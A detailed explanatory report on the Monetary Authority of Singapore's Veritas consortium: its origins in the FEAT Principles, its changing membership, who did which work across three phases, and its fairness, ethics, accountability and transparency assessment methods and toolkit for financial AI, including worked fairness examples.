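# The Veritas consortium: who belonged to it, how the work was divided, and how the Monetary Authority of Singapore ran it

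## What was the Veritas consortium, and why did MAS form it?

The Veritas consortium was a group of banks, insurers, consultancies, technology firms and other bodies that wrote methods and software for checking the AI systems that financial firms use. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, convened it in November 2019. It started with 17 members, including MAS, and had 31 by 2023.

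The consortium built on the FEAT Principles, 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency that MAS had published in 2018. They described how a financial firm should behave when it lets software make or influence decisions about people, but gave no procedure for checking whether a particular system met them. The consortium's task was to write that procedure. Firms could choose whether to use its methods.

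### A regulator with two jobs

MAS supervises banks, insurers and capital markets firms, and is also responsible for making Singapore a place where such firms want to do business. *Monetary Authority of Singapore*, from the National Archives of Singapore, lists both roles among MAS's functions, along with monetary policy and management of the official foreign reserves. Both also have a basis in section 4 of the *Monetary Authority of Singapore Act*, as published by Singapore Statutes Online, which includes among MAS's principal objects to foster "a sound and reputable financial centre" and to grow Singapore "as an internationally competitive financial centre".

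These jobs can conflict. A supervisor worried about a new technology may want firms to slow down, while a development agency wants them to adopt it before their rivals in other cities do. In its 2019 country report, the IMF judged that MAS had struck a good balance between promoting financial innovation and safeguarding stability and investors, but advised it to keep watching that balance closely, partly to protect its reputation.

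MAS argued that its two jobs called for the same approach to AI. When it announced Veritas, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2019) called proper governance critical to trust in automated decisions and presented the project as a way to build a trusted environment for AI adoption in finance. If that is right, a method for checking AI helps MAS as both supervisor and promoter. The announcement cited no evidence that better governance leads to more adoption, so the link is best read as MAS's working assumption.

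### The FEAT Principles

MAS published the principles on 12 November 2018. It developed them with a committee of senior people from industry, co-chaired by David Hardoon, then MAS's chief data officer, and Hsieh Fu Hua, co-founder of the firm PrimePartners (Monetary Authority of Singapore, 2018). Finextra's *Singapore's MAS preps guidelines for ethical use of AI and data analytics* names the banks DBS and OCBC, the insurer Allianz, the telecoms company SingTel and the Singapore stock exchange, SGX, among the organisations on the committee. So before Veritas, MAS had already written one document on AI jointly with firms it regulates.

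The principles cover what MAS calls "artificial intelligence and data analytics", or AIDA. *Meet FEAT* (2018), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, reported that they were believed to be the first guidelines on the subject from any central bank or financial regulator. The chronology in Li's *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas*, a set of slides from MAS's AI Development Office, is consistent with this, since the next financial regulator it lists is Hong Kong's, a year later.

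FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy* reprints all 14 principles. They fall under four headings, and a bank that uses software to decide on personal loans gives a plain example of each:

- Fairness (four principles). The bank should not systematically disadvantage any individual or group through its automated decisions unless it can justify doing so. If the software turns down older applicants more often than younger ones, the bank needs a reason.
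- Ethics (two principles). The bank should hold the software to at least the ethical standards it sets for its staff. If a loan officer may not push credit on someone who plainly cannot afford it, neither may the software.
- Accountability (five principles). Someone with the proper authority inside the bank should approve the use of the software, and the bank answers for it even if an outside vendor built it. A rejected applicant should have a way to appeal, and if she sends in verified proof of a second income, the bank should take it into account.
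- Transparency (three principles). The bank should disclose that it uses such software. An applicant who asks should get a clear explanation of which data the bank used about her and how the data affected the decision.

The principles were not binding rules. In *Building Trust in AI and Data Analytics* (2018), the accountancy firm PwC told its clients that MAS did not intend the principles to be prescriptive, and that firms should match their effort to the importance of each decision. It also advised them to treat the text as a rough blueprint for regulation that MAS had yet to design.

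### What a bank could not settle from the principles

Take the same bank and look more closely at its credit-scoring model, the software that estimates how likely each applicant is to default. The bank approves everyone whose estimated risk falls below a cut-off. It wants to know whether the model meets the first fairness principle, the one on systematic disadvantage, in its treatment of foreign nationals. Suppose the figures look like this (they are invented, to keep the arithmetic simple):

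| | Citizens | Foreign nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Approved, and would repay | 720 | 540 |
| Approved, and would default | 40 | 80 |
| Share of all applicants approved | 76% | 62% |
| Share of good borrowers approved | 90% | 90% |
| Share of approved borrowers who default | 5% | 13% |

Whether the model disadvantages foreign nationals depends on the measure. It approves them at a rate 14 percentage points lower than citizens. But applicants who would repay have a 90% chance of approval in either group. Among approved applicants, foreign nationals default more often, so citizens might complain that the bank takes larger risks on foreign nationals than on them.

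Better engineering will not make the conflict go away. The share of approved borrowers who repay equals the share of good borrowers among the applicants, times the approval rate for good borrowers, divided by the approval rate for everyone. If the bank equalises both approval rates across the groups, the repayment shares must still differ whenever the groups contain different proportions of good borrowers. Somebody has to choose which measure counts. (In practice the bank is worse off than the table suggests, because it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.)

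Lachlan McCalman of Gradient Institute, an Australian non-profit that joined Veritas, described the consortium's early work in *Assessing AI fairness in finance* (2021). He wrote that the principles look simple but contain value-laden questions, such as when a group counts as systematically disadvantaged, and that they offer no guidance on which of the many mathematical measures of fairness to use. Researchers had produced plenty of measures, and governments and companies had produced hundreds of sets of principles, but designers had little guidance on how to connect the two.

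Even after choosing a measure, the bank would need to know how large a gap is acceptable, and the principles contain no threshold. It could try to justify the gap by pointing to the difference in repayment, but PwC noted that the text has no definition of "justified" and no criteria for it, so each firm had to write its own. PwC also found very little on what makes an appeal valid or how detailed a review should be.

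The second fairness principle says that a firm should be able to justify its use of personal attributes. *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics*, by the lawyers Jamieson and Lai (2021), describes a simulated case about the marketing of unsecured loans, which HSBC later worked through for the consortium. When the system did not use nationality, the rejection rate for foreign nationals went up. Although the case was simulated and concerned marketing rather than credit scoring, it shows that a bank cannot satisfy the principle just by removing nationality from its data.

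Even if the bank settles everything above, the principles leave open who should check its claim that the model is fair, and against what evidence. They call for regular review of data, models and decisions, but include no procedure for the review or standard for passing it. Two banks with identical models could reach opposite conclusions and both claim to follow FEAT.

Under the consortium's first method, a firm stated its own fairness aims and an independent assessor judged whether its system met them. MAS could in theory have closed the gap by setting one fairness measure and one required value for all lenders. McCalman thought this a bad idea because each measure reflects an ethical stance, and the right one depends on the system and the people it affects. The consortium's method makes claims of fairness checkable, but it leaves the most contested decision, the choice of aims, to the firm.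 A bank that sets itself an easy aim can pass unless outsiders see the aim and object to it, so McCalman hoped that firms would publish their assessments.

### The announcement of November 2019

MAS announced Veritas on 13 November 2019, at the Singapore FinTech Festival. Heng Swee Keat, the deputy prime minister, highlighted the project there in the speech that set out Singapore's National AI Strategy. MDDI's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Unveiled* (2019) describes the strategy as a plan to use AI to transform the economy and improve citizens' lives, so Veritas was introduced as part of an economic programme as much as a supervisory one.

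Veritas was meant to give firms "a verifiable way" to build the FEAT Principles into their systems. The Monetary Authority of Singapore said it would consist of open-source tools that could be used in different countries and in different lines of business, such as retail and corporate banking. The consortium would start with customer marketing, risk scoring and fraud detection. It would report its findings in the second half of 2020, and other organisations were welcome to join.

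MAS later gave its reasons for choosing the first two areas, credit and marketing, in a statement carried in Finextra's *Monetary Authority of Singapore begins collation of fairness metrics*. Lenders have large amounts of customer data and increasingly use AI to analyse it, so a biased credit model could disadvantage many people. Marketing was becoming digital and automated, and MAS wanted AI to match customers with suitable products.

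MAS did not follow its plan exactly. The first phase covered credit risk scoring and customer marketing, and addressed only the fairness principles. MAS postponed fraud detection to the second phase, which covered it as an insurance topic. The first papers appeared on 6 January 2021, a few days after the end of the promised half-year.

### Why a consortium, and why then

MAS gave a practical reason for bringing in a group. Li describes the challenge as the "practical implementation" of the principles, and the goal as a standardised, modular method with open source code. Developing such a method requires people who know how lenders and insurers build and approve their models, as well as systems to test it on. Banks have both, but they are reluctant to show their systems to anyone because, as McCalman explained, a fairness assessment requires details of a system's aims, performance and customers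 that a bank would not want competitors to see. The first team therefore published case studies on synthetic and open data, while its member banks assessed similar real systems internally. A consultant working alone for MAS would have found that hard to arrange.

The firms had their own reasons to take part. HSBC (2019) described the aim as a common framework to guide the adoption of AI across the industry. Its group chief data officer, Rakshit Kapoor, said customers would benefit most, but he also expected the work to strengthen HSBC's engagement with other regulators and add to its know-how and intellectual property. Helping to write a method that regulators elsewhere might copy would appeal to a global bank.

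David Hardoon, by then MAS's special adviser on AI, presented Veritas as a precaution. He said in MAS's announcement that AI could transform financial services, but that firms had to use it safely and responsibly, and that FEAT and Veritas would give them "the guideposts and toolkit" to do so. A year earlier, when MAS released the FEAT principles, he had similarly argued that the industry needed to think about responsible use because it was using AI on a growing scale. Neither statement mentions a bank whose model had discriminated or a complaint that prompted the work.

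MAS may have known of such a case without disclosing it, since regulators often keep problems at individual firms confidential. Still, the precautionary account is plausible, because MAS could have foreseen the risk without a scandal in Singapore. PwC found in late 2018 that leading banks already used machine learning in marketing, sales, trading, risk and compliance, and examples of AI systems that discriminated by race or gender were well known from other fields.

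### Timeline of the three phases

The work ran in three phases, each ending with publications. The dates come from MAS's announcements at the end of each phase: *Veritas Initiative Addresses Implementation Challenges In The Responsible Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) for Phase One, MAS (2022) for Phase Two and MAS (2023) for Phase Three.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2018 | MAS publishes the FEAT Principles |
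| 13 November 2019 | MAS announces Veritas |
| 28 May 2020 | MAS sets out the details of Phase One |
| 6 January 2021 | Phase One ends with two white papers, one on a method for assessing fairness and one on its use in credit risk scoring and customer marketing, plus open-source code |
| February 2022 | Phase Two ends with five white papers, which extend the method to ethics, accountability and transparency and add insurance cases, and with Veritas Toolkit 1.0, software for the fairness assessment |
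| 26 June 2023 | Phase Three ends with Veritas Toolkit 2.0, which covers all four headings, and a white paper on what seven financial institutions learned from pilots |

A successor project, MindForge, took up generative AI. It published its first white paper in May 2024, according to the law firm Linklaters, and later widened its scope to all kinds of AI. On 7 October 2026 MAS issued guidelines on managing AI risk for every financial institution in Singapore. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), they take effect on 7 October 2027, almost nine years after the FEAT Principles.

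## Who were the members, and how did the list change?

The consortium started with large banks and insurers, most of them foreign. Technology companies joined during 2020 and early 2021, and by 2023 all three of Singapore's large local banks were taking part. No consumer organisation appears among the known members.

MAS named all 17 founders in its first announcement and put the later lists in annexes. For 2020 to 2023, the announcements themselves, press reports and members' statements confirm only some of the names, so this report's lists for those years are incomplete.

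### The 17 founding members

In November 2019 the Monetary Authority of Singapore counted itself as a member, alongside 14 financial institutions and two other organisations:

- Banks (10): Bank of China, BNP Paribas, BNY Mellon, DBS, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), MUFG, Standard Chartered, UnionBank of the Philippines and United Overseas Bank (UOB)
- Insurers (4): AXA, Ping An, Prudential Assurance Company Singapore and the reinsurer Swiss Re
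- Consultancy (1): EY
- State-owned company (1): SGInnovate, which supports technology start-ups
- Regulator (1): MAS

At the launch, David Hardoon called good governance "essential to AI adoption in the financial industry". This suggests that MAS started with financial institutions so that the firms expected to practise good governance would help write the methods.

SGInnovate's job was to bring in outside experts to talk to the members. The first session, two days after the announcement, featured Simon Chesterman, dean of law at the National University of Singapore, and Nicolas Chapados, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Element AI. Element AI was a member of the consortium six months later.

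### From 17 to 25

In MAS's *“Fairness Metrics” To Aid Responsible AI Adoption In Financial Services* (2020), published on 28 May, the regulator reported that eight members had joined, for a total of 25. Since 17 plus 8 is 25, no founder had left by then. The Business Times' *MAS to create 'fairness metrics' for AI, analytics adoption in financial services* gave this breakdown:

| Kind | Members | Number |
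|---|---|---|
| Financial institutions | The 14 founders and two others | 16 |
| Regulator | MAS | 1 |
| State-owned company | SGInnovate | 1 |
| Consultancy | EY | 1 |
| Associations | CFA Society Singapore (investment professionals), Bankers Association for Finance and Trade | 2 |
| Technology companies | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Element AI | 3 |
| Joint entry | IAG Firemark Labs and Gradient Institute | 1 |
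| Total | | 25 |

The consortium had 25 members if Gradient Institute and IAG Firemark Labs, the innovation arm of an Australian insurer, count as one of the nine entries outside the financial institutions, and 26 if they are counted separately. Counting them as one also fits the number of newcomers, since six of the nine entries were new and the number of financial institutions had risen by two.

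No source names those two institutions. The Business Times quoted Citi's Singapore head, Amol Gupte, on the responsible use of AI in the same article as HSBC and MAS, which hints that Citi may have been one of them but doesn't confirm it. In March 2021 Truera (2021), a company that sells software for explaining AI models, listed Citibank and Goldman Sachs as members. Neither was a founder, so they could be the missing pair, but they could also have joined later.

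Members had different roles, so a firm on the list might have built a method or only commented on a draft. Microsoft (2020) announced that it had joined as an "Advisory member" and would share research and open-source tools. *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas* (Li, 2021) lists four classes of member for Phase Two. Lead members drove the work on the use cases, and other financial institutions supplied business knowledge and feedback. Advisory members gave expertise and reviewed the white paper, while facilitators helped run the programme.

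### From 25 to 31

In January 2021 the Monetary Authority of Singapore still counted 25 members, but it referred readers to separate lists for Phase One and Phase Two, so the membership had evidently changed. Central Banking's *MAS completes first phase of AI ethics initiative* named Google, which was not in the May 2020 breakdown, among the consortium's technology firms. Two months later Truera mentioned the consultancy Accenture, which was also new, and announced that it had itself been appointed co-leader of a working group.

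If the figure of 25 described the Phase Two list, some members must have left to make room, though no source reports a departure. The most likely to have left are Element AI, Gradient Institute and IAG Firemark Labs, which helped build the Phase One method but were in none of the Phase Two core teams.

MAS put the consortium at 27 "industry players" in February 2022 and 31 in June 2023. For Phase Two, sources confirm 17 names apart from MAS:

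- Banks: Bank of China, BNY Mellon, Citi, DBS, Goldman Sachs, HSBC, Standard Chartered and UOB
- Insurers: AXA, Ping An, Prudential and Swiss Re
- Technology companies and consultancies: Accenture, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Truera

According to the Monetary Authority of Singapore's announcement, Phase Three had 11 members: Accenture, Bank of China, BNY Mellon, DBS, Google, HSBC, OCBC, Singlife, Standard Chartered, Swiss Re and UOB. The announcement also mentioned IBM and SAS, but as suppliers that were building the Veritas Toolkit into their own products, so they may not have been members.

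It is unclear whether the later totals include MAS, as the first two did. The wording suggests that they do not. Swiss Re wrote of "a consortium of 27 companies" created by MAS, and Privacy World, a blog by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, described 31 industry players led by MAS. A central bank is not normally called an "industry player". If the later totals exclude MAS, the number of outside members almost doubled, from 16 to 31, and the usual comparison of 17 with 31 slightly understates the growth.

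### The late arrival of OCBC

Singapore has three large local banks, DBS, UOB and OCBC. Only OCBC was missing from the founding list, although it had sat on the committee that helped MAS write the FEAT Principles.

By June 2023, OCBC was one of four banks that had helped test version 2.0 of the toolkit, and one of seven financial institutions that had piloted the Veritas methods within their own governance. MAS had said in February 2022 that the consortium would run such pilots with selected members, so OCBC was very probably a member by the time it took part. For the same reason, Singlife, a Singapore insurer that also ran a pilot, was very probably a member too.

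Neither OCBC nor MAS appears to have publicly explained OCBC's initial absence. It looks less odd given that, of the five organisations Finextra named on the FEAT committee, only DBS became a founding member of Veritas. OCBC could have joined at any point after November 2019, and may have been one of the two unnamed institutions of May 2020.

### Whose interests did the members represent?

Only two of the 14 founding financial institutions, DBS and UOB, belonged to Singaporean groups. Three of the others were Chinese, three were British, two were French, and one each came from Japan, the Philippines, Switzerland and the United States. This mix suited MAS's plan for tools that firms could use in different countries, because many of the firms writing the methods also had to satisfy regulators outside Singapore.

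Smaller firms had less say. The founding list includes no small lender or fintech company, although Accenture wrote that regular feedback from the wider consortium kept the methods relevant to financial firms "of all sizes and maturity". MAS also regulates specialist asset managers, but none is among the confirmed members up to 2023.

The technology companies had something to sell to the other members. In its announcement, for example, Microsoft affirmed its commitment to responsible AI and promised to support its customers' "digital transformation". It also cited a survey it had run with the research firm IDC, in which 52% of financial institutions in the region had adopted AI. A cloud provider gains if banks trust AI enough to use more of it, and it also benefits from regular discussions with the regulator that supervises its customers.

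Truera had a more direct interest. It launched in August 2020 and was co-leading the work on transparency seven months later. Its product helped firms explain and check their models, and the method it worked on would help them decide how much explanation a model needed. A method that required a lot of explanation could increase the market for such software. Standard Chartered, which worked on the same method, was already a Truera customer. One of Truera's two representatives, Shameek Kundu, had been the bank's chief data officer and had helped draft the FEAT Principles.

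There were still good reasons to choose Truera. Its other representative, Anupam Datta, was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who had studied explainable AI for years, and few banks would have had comparable expertise in house. The consortium also published the method, so outsiders could check it for bias towards one vendor's product, and no source reports that they found any.

No organisation representing customers belonged to the consortium in 2019 or May 2020, when the only unnamed members were financial institutions. The two associations that joined in 2020 represented investment professionals and banks. The known members for 2022 and 2023 include no consumer body either, and the phrase "industry players" makes one unlikely among the unnamed members.

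Of the members, Gradient Institute came closest to being independent. Its chief practitioner, McCalman, hoped that firms would publish their assessments, but that would let outsiders comment only after the method was finished. While the consortium was writing the method, MAS was the only member with a public duty to look after customers, and it was also trying to promote the use of AI. A group representing borrowers might have pushed harder on questions the FEAT Principles left open, such as how large a gap between groups a bank may justify.

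### How the membership carried over to MindForge

Heng Swee Keat announced MindForge, a project to examine generative AI, on 26 June 2023, the day MAS released version 2.0 of the Veritas Toolkit. The MindForge Consortium's *Emerging Risks and Opportunities of Generative AI for Banks* says the project built on Veritas. Much of the first phase was spent checking whether the FEAT Principles and the Veritas methods still worked for generative AI.

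MAS's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop Generative AI Risk Framework* (2023) lists 11 participants: the banks Citi, DBS, HSBC, OCBC, Standard Chartered and UOB; the technology firms Google Cloud and Microsoft; Accenture; the Association of Banks in Singapore; and MAS. All except the association are confirmed to have taken part in Veritas. No insurers were included because this phase dealt only with banking.

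The white paper's acknowledgements name 72 people and give a rough idea of how many each organisation supplied. The six banks had 46, Accenture, Google and Microsoft together had 23, and MAS had three. HSBC had the most, with 13, followed by Accenture with 11. The Association of Banks had none. Microsoft's eight included a sales leader for financial institutions and an account director as well as engineers. Li Xuchun, who had presented Veritas for MAS in 2021, was the project director.

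MindForge then took in the rest of the financial sector, and widened its subject to older kinds of AI and to agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Project MindForge* gives the members of the second phase:

- Banks (12): Citi, DBS, GXS, HSBC, Julius Baer, Maybank, MUFG, OCBC, SMBC, Standard Chartered, UBS and UOB
- Insurers (8): AIA, Great Eastern Life, HSBC Life, Income Insurance, Manulife, MSIG, Munich Re and Prudential
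- Capital market firms (4): BlackRock, Eastspring Investments, GIC and State Street
- Associations (5): the industry bodies for banks, general insurers, life insurers, investment managers and fintech firms
- Technology and consulting partners (4): Accenture, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft

The list has 33 members, or 34 with MAS. Human Resources Online reported 34 members "alongside MAS", which is one too many. It most likely counted MAS twice.

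The table below shows which of the main Veritas members went on to join MindForge. A question mark means that no source makes clear whether the firm was a member at that stage.

| Member | Veritas, Nov 2019 | Veritas, 2021–22 | Veritas, 2023 | MindForge, first phase | MindForge, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBS, HSBC, Standard Chartered, UOB | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OCBC | No | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
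| Citi | No | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes |
| MUFG | Yes | ? | ? | No | Yes |
| Prudential | Yes | Yes | ? | No | Yes |
| Bank of China, BNY Mellon, Swiss Re | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AXA, Ping An | Yes | Yes | ? | No | No |
| BNP Paribas, ICBC, UnionBank | Yes | ? | ? | No | No |
| Goldman Sachs | No | Yes | ? | No | No |
| Singlife | No | ? | Yes | No | No |
| Accenture, Google | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
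| Microsoft | No | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon Web Services | No | Yes | ? | No | Yes |
| Truera | No | Yes | ? | No | No |
| EY, SGInnovate | Yes | ? | ? | No | No |

Six of the 14 founding financial institutions reached MindForge's second phase. The other eight included all three Chinese firms and Swiss Re, which had worked on the insurance cases. MAS did not explain the selection, so it is hard to tell which firms declined and which it never invited. The large technology companies were more likely to continue than the specialists. All four technology and consulting partners in the second phase had taken part in Veritas, but Truera, Element AI and Gradient Institute were not among them.

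The group also became more Singaporean. Seven of the 24 financial institutions were local (DBS, GXS, OCBC, UOB, Great Eastern, Income and the sovereign wealth fund GIC), compared with two of 14 in 2019. The five associations gave smaller firms at least indirect representation, which they had lacked in Veritas, but consumers still had none.

When the second phase ended in March 2026, MAS planned to keep the group together in another form. MAS's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) describes a new working group of MindForge members and other practitioners under BuildFin.ai, a programme that connects financial firms with technology providers and research institutes. *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (Lim, 2026) reports that by July, MAS and industry partners were working on safeguards for AI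 agents under that programme.

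## Which members did which part of the work?

Small core teams wrote the methods and the software, and most other members commented on drafts. MAS and the participants credited six organisations with specific work in Phase One, nine in Phase Two and eleven in Phase Three. Only UOB and HSBC received credit in all three phases.

Li sorted Phase Two members into four classes. The lead members drove the use cases, while the others gave feedback, advised or ran the programme. The software company Truera co-led a team, so leading was not limited to banks and insurers.

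The table covers every member with a known task. A dash means that no source credits the member with one in that phase.

| Member | Phase One | Phase Two | Phase Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| UOB | Credit risk scoring | Ethics and accountability; toolkit support | Toolkit test; governance pilot |
| HSBC | Customer marketing | Transparency; toolkit support | Governance pilot |
| Element AI | Credit risk scoring | – | – |
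| Gradient Institute, IAG Firemark Labs | Customer marketing | – | – |
| EY | Fairness method | – | – |
| Accenture | – | Fairness; ethics and accountability; toolkit | Toolkit |
| Bank of China | – | Toolkit | Toolkit |
| Swiss Re | – | Fairness | Transparency case study |
| Standard Chartered | – | Transparency; toolkit support | Governance pilot |
| BNY Mellon | – | Toolkit support | Toolkit test; governance pilot |
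| AXA | – | Ethics and accountability | – |
| Truera | – | Transparency | – |
| DBS, OCBC | – | – | Toolkit test; governance pilot |
| Singlife | – | – | Governance pilot |
| Google | – | – | Fraud detection case study |

Nine of the consortium's 27 members took part in Phase Two. Eight sat on the core teams, and BNY Mellon supported the toolkit. About the same share took part in Phase Three, 11 of 31, but seven of them were trying out existing methods or software. The other four wrote software or case studies.

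These counts reveal little about what the remaining members did. McCalman wrote that the rest of the consortium reviewed the Phase One method, and Accenture's *Creating groundbreaking guidelines for responsible AI* (2022) mentions regular feedback in Phase Two. Neither gives an example of a resulting change. The table omits members without a credited task, however much they contributed through feedback. DBS, a founder, has no credited task before 2023, and it is impossible to tell how much it contributed until then.

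### Phase One: the fairness method

UOB and Element AI worked on credit risk scoring. DigiconAsia reported that they would concentrate on unsecured lending, where the borrower puts up no collateral. HSBC, IAG Firemark Labs and Gradient Institute worked on customer marketing, and HSBC led that team, according to HSBC (2020). McCalman also counted EY as a core member, although MAS had not placed it on either team.

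In May 2020 MAS described the job as developing "fairness metrics". The teams delivered a broader, five-part procedure in which measurement is the third part. A metric alone would have been of limited use because somebody first has to decide what the system should achieve and whom it could hurt.

The customer marketing team worked through a simulated campaign for unsecured personal loans. The accounts by McCalman and by Jamieson and Lai show what the team had to deliver at each step:

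- A. Describe the system's objectives and context. The team set out the business aim, the fairness aims, and the harms and benefits of the campaign. It reasoned that if marketing causes someone to take a loan they would not otherwise have taken, the marketing system bears some responsibility for what the loan does to them.
- B. Examine data and models for unintended bias. Foreign nationals had a lower approval rate in the past, so a model that learned from past decisions could disadvantage them further. The bank could counter this by adjusting the threshold for them.
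- C. Measure disadvantage. One measure was how far the campaign raised the default rate above that of "walk-in" customers, both overall and for groups at particular risk.
- D. Justify the use of personal attributes. The team justified keeping nationality in the model by the higher rejection rate without it.
- E. Examine monitoring and review. HSBC suggested an analysis before each campaign, checks on the system's output while it ran, and a review by senior managers afterwards.

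Step C shows why the earlier steps matter. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 4% of walk-in borrowers default, compared with 6% of those the campaign brings in, and that among low-income borrowers the rates are 5% and 13%. The campaign might contact rich and poor customers at the same rate and still do most of its harm to the poor. A team that had not listed default as a harm in step A would probably never have checked these rates.

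The people responsible for a system answer 18 questions across the five parts. They first decide the scope of the assessment and gather the information, then choose measures and explain the choice. Their answers go to an independent assessor.

A full assessment is a lot of work for one model, and a large bank may have hundreds. McCalman conceded that fully assessing all of them might be impossible, so the depth of assessment depends on the model's risk. A bank could exempt a model that only informs future research and save the full set of questions for complex, autonomous systems that affect many people.

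McCalman also acknowledged that most of the measures treat all harms as equal, even though a cancelled credit card can be a disaster for someone short of money and only a nuisance to a wealthy customer. There is also no agreed way to weigh the harm of wrongly refusing one loan against the benefit of granting another.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore says the teams released separate code for each use case, in addition to the two white papers. According to Gradient Institute's *Using harms and benefits to ground practical AI fairness assessments in finance*, researchers from Gradient Institute and Element AI taught the method in March 2021 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness in computing. This introduced the method to specialists outside finance. The banks did not release their evidence on whether it worked on real systems, which was a harder test.

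### Phase Two: three methods and a toolkit

For the second phase MAS listed four core teams:

| Core team | What it developed | Where the team applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re, Accenture | A refined fairness method | Predictive underwriting in life insurance |
| UOB, AXA, Accenture | An ethics and accountability method | Customer marketing; insurance fraud detection |
| Standard Chartered, HSBC, Truera | A transparency method | Credit risk scoring; customer marketing |
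| Accenture, Bank of China | Veritas Toolkit 1.0 | – |

Accenture was on three of the four teams, more than any other member. That probably helped keep the methods and software consistent. It also gave one consultancy a central role in developing a standard that it later advised financial firms on.

The three methods have separate white papers, numbered 3A, 3B and 3C. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies for responsible use of AI* lists their titles. Document 3 covers the FEAT Principles as a whole, and Document 4 contains the case studies. The package includes a checklist for firms to use while developing a system.

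The fairness team had firms assess a system at checkpoints as they design it, prepare the data, build and validate the model, and put it into use, instead of examining a finished model. Swiss Re's *A journey into Responsible AI* explains the case study, which is the most detailed public example of a Veritas assessment that produced a failing result.

A hypothetical insurer wants to sell life insurance to its existing customers. A model picks out those who can go through a simplified application, and the worry is that it leaves out people who should qualify. The insurer therefore compares the false negative rate across groups:

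false negative rate = qualifying customers who get no simplified offer ÷ all qualifying customers

Under the insurer's rule, this rate should not differ by more than 20% between groups. The model met that limit for ethnicity but not for gender, because it wrongly left out too many men compared with women at a similar level of actuarial risk. The insurer then set separate cut-offs for men and women, which brought the ratio within the limit.

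Swiss Re took the 20% from the Four-Fifths Rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law. That rule normally compares how often employers select people from different groups, and it becomes much stricter when applied to rare errors. If the model wrongly leaves out 10% of qualifying women and 14% of qualifying men (again, invented figures), the error rate is 40% higher for men, and the model clearly fails. But 90% of the qualifying women and 86% of the qualifying men get the offer, and those rates differ by less than 5%, so the same model passes easily on that measure. The weakness of letting firms set their own aims is that an insurer that preferred to pass could have chosen the second measure.

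Using separate cut-offs as the remedy also means that a man and a woman with identical scores can get different answers purely because of their gender. The insurer would have to justify that under the second fairness principle, which covers personal attributes.

Because the data were synthetic, the failure on gender is not evidence about insurers in Singapore. Swiss Re had helped insurers in South East Asia launch similar systems, four of which were in production, but the case study does not assess them. Swiss Re also raised a problem that the method does not solve. An insurer needs data on ethnicity to check for ethnic bias, but under the principle of data minimisation it should collect as little personal data as it can.

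### Customer marketing under different principles

Three teams assessed customer marketing over the two phases. No source shows that they examined the same model, so their findings cannot be combined to judge one system. The findings do show how the question an assessment asks changes with the principle being applied.

For the fairness team of Phase One, the question was who gains and who loses from a loan campaign. This depends on what would have happened without the campaign. The toolkit's marketing example, described on PyPI's *Veritas Toolkit*, the software's download page, uses an "uplift" model to choose existing customers for a sales call about a loan. Such a model estimates how much the call itself changes a customer's behaviour:

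uplift = chance of taking the loan if called − chance of taking it if not called

If a customer has an 8% chance of borrowing after a call and a 5% chance without one, the uplift is 3 percentage points. Across a large group of such customers, about three in every eight loans would be due to the call. Under the team's principle of responsibility, the bank has to answer for the consequences of those loans.

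UOB, AXA and Accenture examined the ethics and accountability of marketing. Firms already handled ethics through written policies and judgement, and the new method added ways to measure whether they kept their commitments. For example, a bank that promises not to push credit on people who cannot afford it might cap the share of campaign loans that go to heavily indebted customers, and name the manager who must stop the campaign if it exceeds the cap. A campaign that treated all groups equally badly could pass the fairness assessment but fail this one. MAS credited the work to the three firms jointly, but UOB probably supplied the marketing case and AXA the fraud detection case, since Li's plan listed marketing under banking and fraud detection under insurance.

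HSBC worked on marketing again in the transparency team, with Standard Chartered and Truera. Their method helps a firm decide whether a model needs explaining, and how much, to its own staff and to outsiders. Testing it on both marketing and credit scoring made sense because the answers differ between them. An applicant who is refused a loan has an obvious interest in knowing why. Someone who never receives a sales call may not know that they were left out because of a model, although the bank's staff still need to understand how the model selects customers.

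McCalman had expected the separate methods to merge eventually into one assessment, since questions of ethics and transparency are hard to separate from fairness. The common checklist partly merged them.

### Phase Three: the toolkit, the pilots and two case studies

Accenture and Bank of China remained the main developers for Toolkit 2.0, and BNY Mellon, DBS, OCBC and UOB tested it. Li's 2021 plan included code for both fairness and transparency in Phase Two, but the transparency code came only with this version, in June 2023.

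To use the software, a bank loads its model's predictions and the real outcomes, then names the groups it wants to compare. The credit-scoring example on PyPI defines the groups by sex and marital status and sets the fairness threshold at 80, presumably the four-fifths rule again. The toolkit calculates the fairness measures, shows how much performance the bank would lose by making the model fairer, and looks for the variables that contribute most to a bias. It offers several ways to reduce the bias, such as changing the cut-offs. It can also show which factors mattered most to the model, either overall or for a single customer.

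The bank still chooses the groups and threshold. The functions on the download page deal only with fairness and transparency. MAS announced that version 2.0 also included the ethics and accountability methods, but much of that work consists of questions about policies and responsibilities that staff have to answer themselves.

Seven firms then tried to fit the Veritas methods into their internal governance: BNY Mellon, DBS, HSBC, OCBC, Singlife, Standard Chartered and UOB. The Monetary Authority of Singapore concluded from their experience that firms need a consistent framework across the countries where they operate, should match the amount of governance to the risk of each use, and should train their AI staff in responsible practice.

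MAS reported no measured results from these pilots. Its summary omits how many systems the firms assessed, how long this took, how many systems failed, and whether any customer received a different decision as a result. The lessons are sensible but predictable, and the second was already part of the Phase One method.

The choice of firms also limits what the pilots can show. Four of the seven (BNY Mellon, HSBC, Standard Chartered and UOB) had helped to develop the methods or the toolkit in Phase Two, so they knew the material and had a stake in its success. The experience of DBS, OCBC and Singlife is a better guide to how an outside firm would cope, but MAS did not report it separately.

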